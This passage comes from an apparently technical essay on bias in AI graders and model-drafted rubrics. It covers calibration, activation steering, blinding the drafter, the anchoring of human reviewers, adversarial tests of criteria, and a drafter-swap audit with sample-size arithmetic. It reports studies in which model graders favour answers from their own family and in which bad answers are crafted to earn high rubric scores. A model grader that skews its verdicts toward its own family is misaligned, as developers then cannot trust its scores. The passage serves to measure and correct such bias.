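The paraphrasing result is consistent with the earlier one because the two tests measure different things. The leakage score falls when rewriting brings two graders' verdicts closer together, even if neither becomes more accurate. Error bias compares a grader's verdicts with people's, so it includes any reason for overrating the GPT-4 side, such as a bias toward long answers, which paraphrasing may leave unchanged. The earlier test also targeted one feature at a time, while the later one used general paraphrasing to reduce similarities in wording and style.

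Calibration, which adjusts scores after grading, worked only when the correction suited the type of comparison. It also requires a record of who wrote each answer, so that the software can adjust the right one even if the grader doesn't see that record. Calibration might correct the drafter's bias as well as the grader's if people supply the held-out verdicts without using the rubric, but if they use it, their verdicts will contain the drafter's bias too.

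Calibration is better suited to ranking models than to training them. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.05 from every score that family A's answers receive. Under GRPO, all the answers in a group come from the same model, so the group's average also falls by 0.05 and every advantage stays the same. The correction would affect training only if it varied between answers, for example by taking points only from those with headings.

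### Changing the grader

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity as it runs. Their grader, Llama 3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which of its votes were justified. The researchers built the steering pattern by averaging differences in the model's activity and, separately, by optimisation. They also fine-tuned a version of the grader for comparison. The table shows the share of votes that each method reversed. An ideal method would reverse all the votes in the first column of figures and none in the others.

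| Method | Unjustified votes for itself (%) | Justified votes for itself (%) | Justified votes for its rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 49 | 11 | 8 |
| Averaged steering, names hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Averaged steering, names shown | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Optimised steering, names hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Optimised steering, names shown | 23 | 78 | 83 |

Averaged steering mostly made the grader vote for its rival, whether or not the rival deserved it, although Barzdukas and colleagues emphasise the 97 per cent. Fine-tuning corrected fewer biased votes but spoiled far fewer sound ones. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so most developers who use another company's model cannot use it. The experiment covered one small grader and one task, and did not test whether steering could change the criteria that a drafter writes.

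Changing the grading instructions is easier. Yang and colleagues, who had measured self-preference on answers of nearly equal quality, reduced it by an average of 31.5 per cent by asking graders to compare the answers on one dimension at a time instead of overall. The five criteria in the medical study did not reduce self-preference, perhaps because graders could ignore them when ranking.

### Blinding the drafter

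A model drafting a rubric can learn from its instructions, sample answers or the reference answer which model's answers the rubric will score. To prevent this, a developer can give the drafter only the prompt and finalize the rubric before any model answers the prompt. This also prevents a related model's reference answer from influencing the criteria, but the drafter's own habits can still influence them.

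Withholding the reference answer may also make the rubric worse, as it did in the medical training experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. A developer could instead give the drafter an expert's reference answer, or human-written rubrics for similar questions, which provide specialist detail without exposing it to answers from its own family. In *RubricRAG*, retrieving such rubrics as examples brought drafted criteria closer to human-written ones.

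### The danger of reviewing a fluent draft

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review and improve drafted rubrics, and say that this still takes much less time than writing them from scratch. However, a reviewer who starts from a polished draft may anchor on it, judging small details of the listed criteria without asking what the list should contain.

Studies of labelling show that anchoring can be strong. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts agreed with a model's labels 43.9 per cent of the time when they worked alone and 71.5 per cent when they saw its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, a model's suggestions moved the workers' labels towards the model's and made the workers more confident but no faster. Testing the model against these labels raised its score on some categories by as much as 0.56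 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Accepting a good suggestion is not a mistake, and neither study involved rubrics. But if reviewers treat criteria the same way, they will approve many of the drafter's preferences, and the developer will mistake their approval for an independent check. Hiding the drafter's name would keep reviewers from trusting or distrusting a rubric because of its source, but they could still anchor on the text.

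One way to avoid this is to collect experts' judgements before a model drafts anything. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a model infer criteria from comments reviewers wrote beside particular passages. They tested the criteria by having a model use them to predict reviewers' comments on new texts. Across nine tasks, the predictions averaged 4.93 out of 10 with the refined rubrics and 2.90 without a rubric.

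The gains were smaller on the two tasks with real review comments, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. For the other seven tasks, the researchers had generated the comments from existing rubrics, so there were clear criteria to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made the predictions and graded them in the main experiment. The method reduces the risk of anchoring, but a model still decides how to turn the comments into criteria.

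### What a reviewer can do with a draft

A reviewer can guard against anchoring by writing a short list of criteria before opening the draft. The reviewer can then compare the two lists to find possible omissions in the draft and check whether there is a reason to keep its additional criteria. This takes time, so a developer may have to limit it to a sample of prompts. The gap between human and drafted criteria in RubricBench suggests the effort is worthwhile for difficult prompts.

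The reviewer can then remove criteria that are matters of taste by asking what a user would lose if an answer failed each one. In the medicine example, a user loses little without headings but could be harmed by a missing dose. The human-preference filter that Roy and colleagues used automates part of this check. It raised graders' accuracy in picking the preferred answer from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent, but on one dataset the share of criteria that applied to a typical prompt fell from 58 to 34 per cent. The filter also keeps a criterion about headings if the people who supplied the preferences liked headings.

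The reviewer can look for failures that the criteria miss by trying to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. Roy and colleagues had one model attack each criterion in this way while another checked whether the high-scoring answers violated the criterion's purpose. The attacks succeeded 46.4 per cent of the time against the original criteria. After the researchers added limits, exceptions and clearer conditions, the rate fell to 36.0 per cent, with little loss of agreement between graders. People confirmed only 72.7 per cent of a sample of the violations that the checking model reported, so a human should check the reported violations before changing a rubric in response.

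Reviewers should be careful about asking a model to polish their corrections. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), adding examples to human-written criteria improved agreement between model graders and people by 3 to 4 per cent with yes-or-no grading. Having a model expand the criteria reduced agreement by 15 to 20 per cent, probably because the longer versions changed the original meaning or emphasis.

A rubric can read well and still produce poor scores. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a study in which GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6 per cent of the time without a rubric and 42.9 per cent with simple model-written rubrics. Roy and colleagues therefore check whether criteria are well formed, whether the scores they produce are stable, whether those scores match human preferences, and whether bad answers can earn high marks. No source of rubrics they tested was best on all four checks.

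None of those checks shows which model family benefits. A reviewer can find out by scoring answers from two families and calculating how much each criterion contributes to the gap:

$$g_j=\frac{w_j\,(p_{j,A}-p_{j,B})}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *p<sub>j,A</sub>* and *p<sub>j,B</sub>* are the shares of each family's answers that meet it. The contributions add up to family A's lead. If 90 per cent of A's answers and 30 per cent of B's have headings, a criterion that rewards headings with 2 points out of 10 adds 0.12 to A's lead. The reviewer can start with the largest contributions and ask whether each reflects a real difference in quality.

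### A drafter-swap audit

This breakdown shows which criteria favour A, but not whether another drafter would have written them. To find out, a developer can have one model from family A and one from family B draft rubrics for the same prompts, given only the prompts and identical instructions. A model from each family then answers every prompt. The developer removes the names and shuffles the criteria from both rubrics together, so the grader cannot tell which drafter wrote each one. The grader, who can be a person or a model from a third family, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Software then restores the weights and calculates the drafter effect for every prompt.

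The number of prompts depends on how much the effect varies between them. With a standard deviation *σ* of 0.30, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect *δ* of 0.05 requires

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2.8^2\times0.30^2}{0.05^2}\approx282$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 the chance of detection at 80 per cent. The standard deviation is an assumption, so the developer should estimate it in a small trial first. If it were 0.40, the audit would need about 502 prompts. With the standard deviation originally assumed, if half the variance came from chance differences between drafts, averaging three drafts from each model would reduce the number of prompts to 188.

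With 282 prompts, ten criteria per rubric and two answers, the grader makes 11,280 judgements. At a minute each, these would take a person 188 hours. A developer could use a model from a third family to grade the full set and have people repeat the judgements for 50 prompts, which would take about 33 hours. That sample is too small to measure a drafter effect of 0.05, but it could show whether the model grader makes more mistakes on one family's answers.

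If the average effect is 0.06, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.025 to 0.095. That would be good evidence that changing the drafter changes the gap between the families. As with any drafter effect, it would not show which rubric is better or whether either drafter intended to help its family.

An average near zero would not show that the rubrics are sound either, because the subtraction cancels any faults that the drafters share. A tilt towards A on medical questions could also cancel a tilt towards B on writing. An audit with 282 prompts would usually miss a true average of 0.02, which could still affect training when answers are otherwise equal. The result applies only to the models and kinds of prompt in the audit, so the developer would have to repeat the audit after a major change to either.

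The same audit could test whether blinding the drafters helps. The developer would repeat it after telling the drafters which model families the rubric will compare, and then again after also showing them sample answers from their own family. A larger drafter effect in either run would show that the added information is worth withholding.
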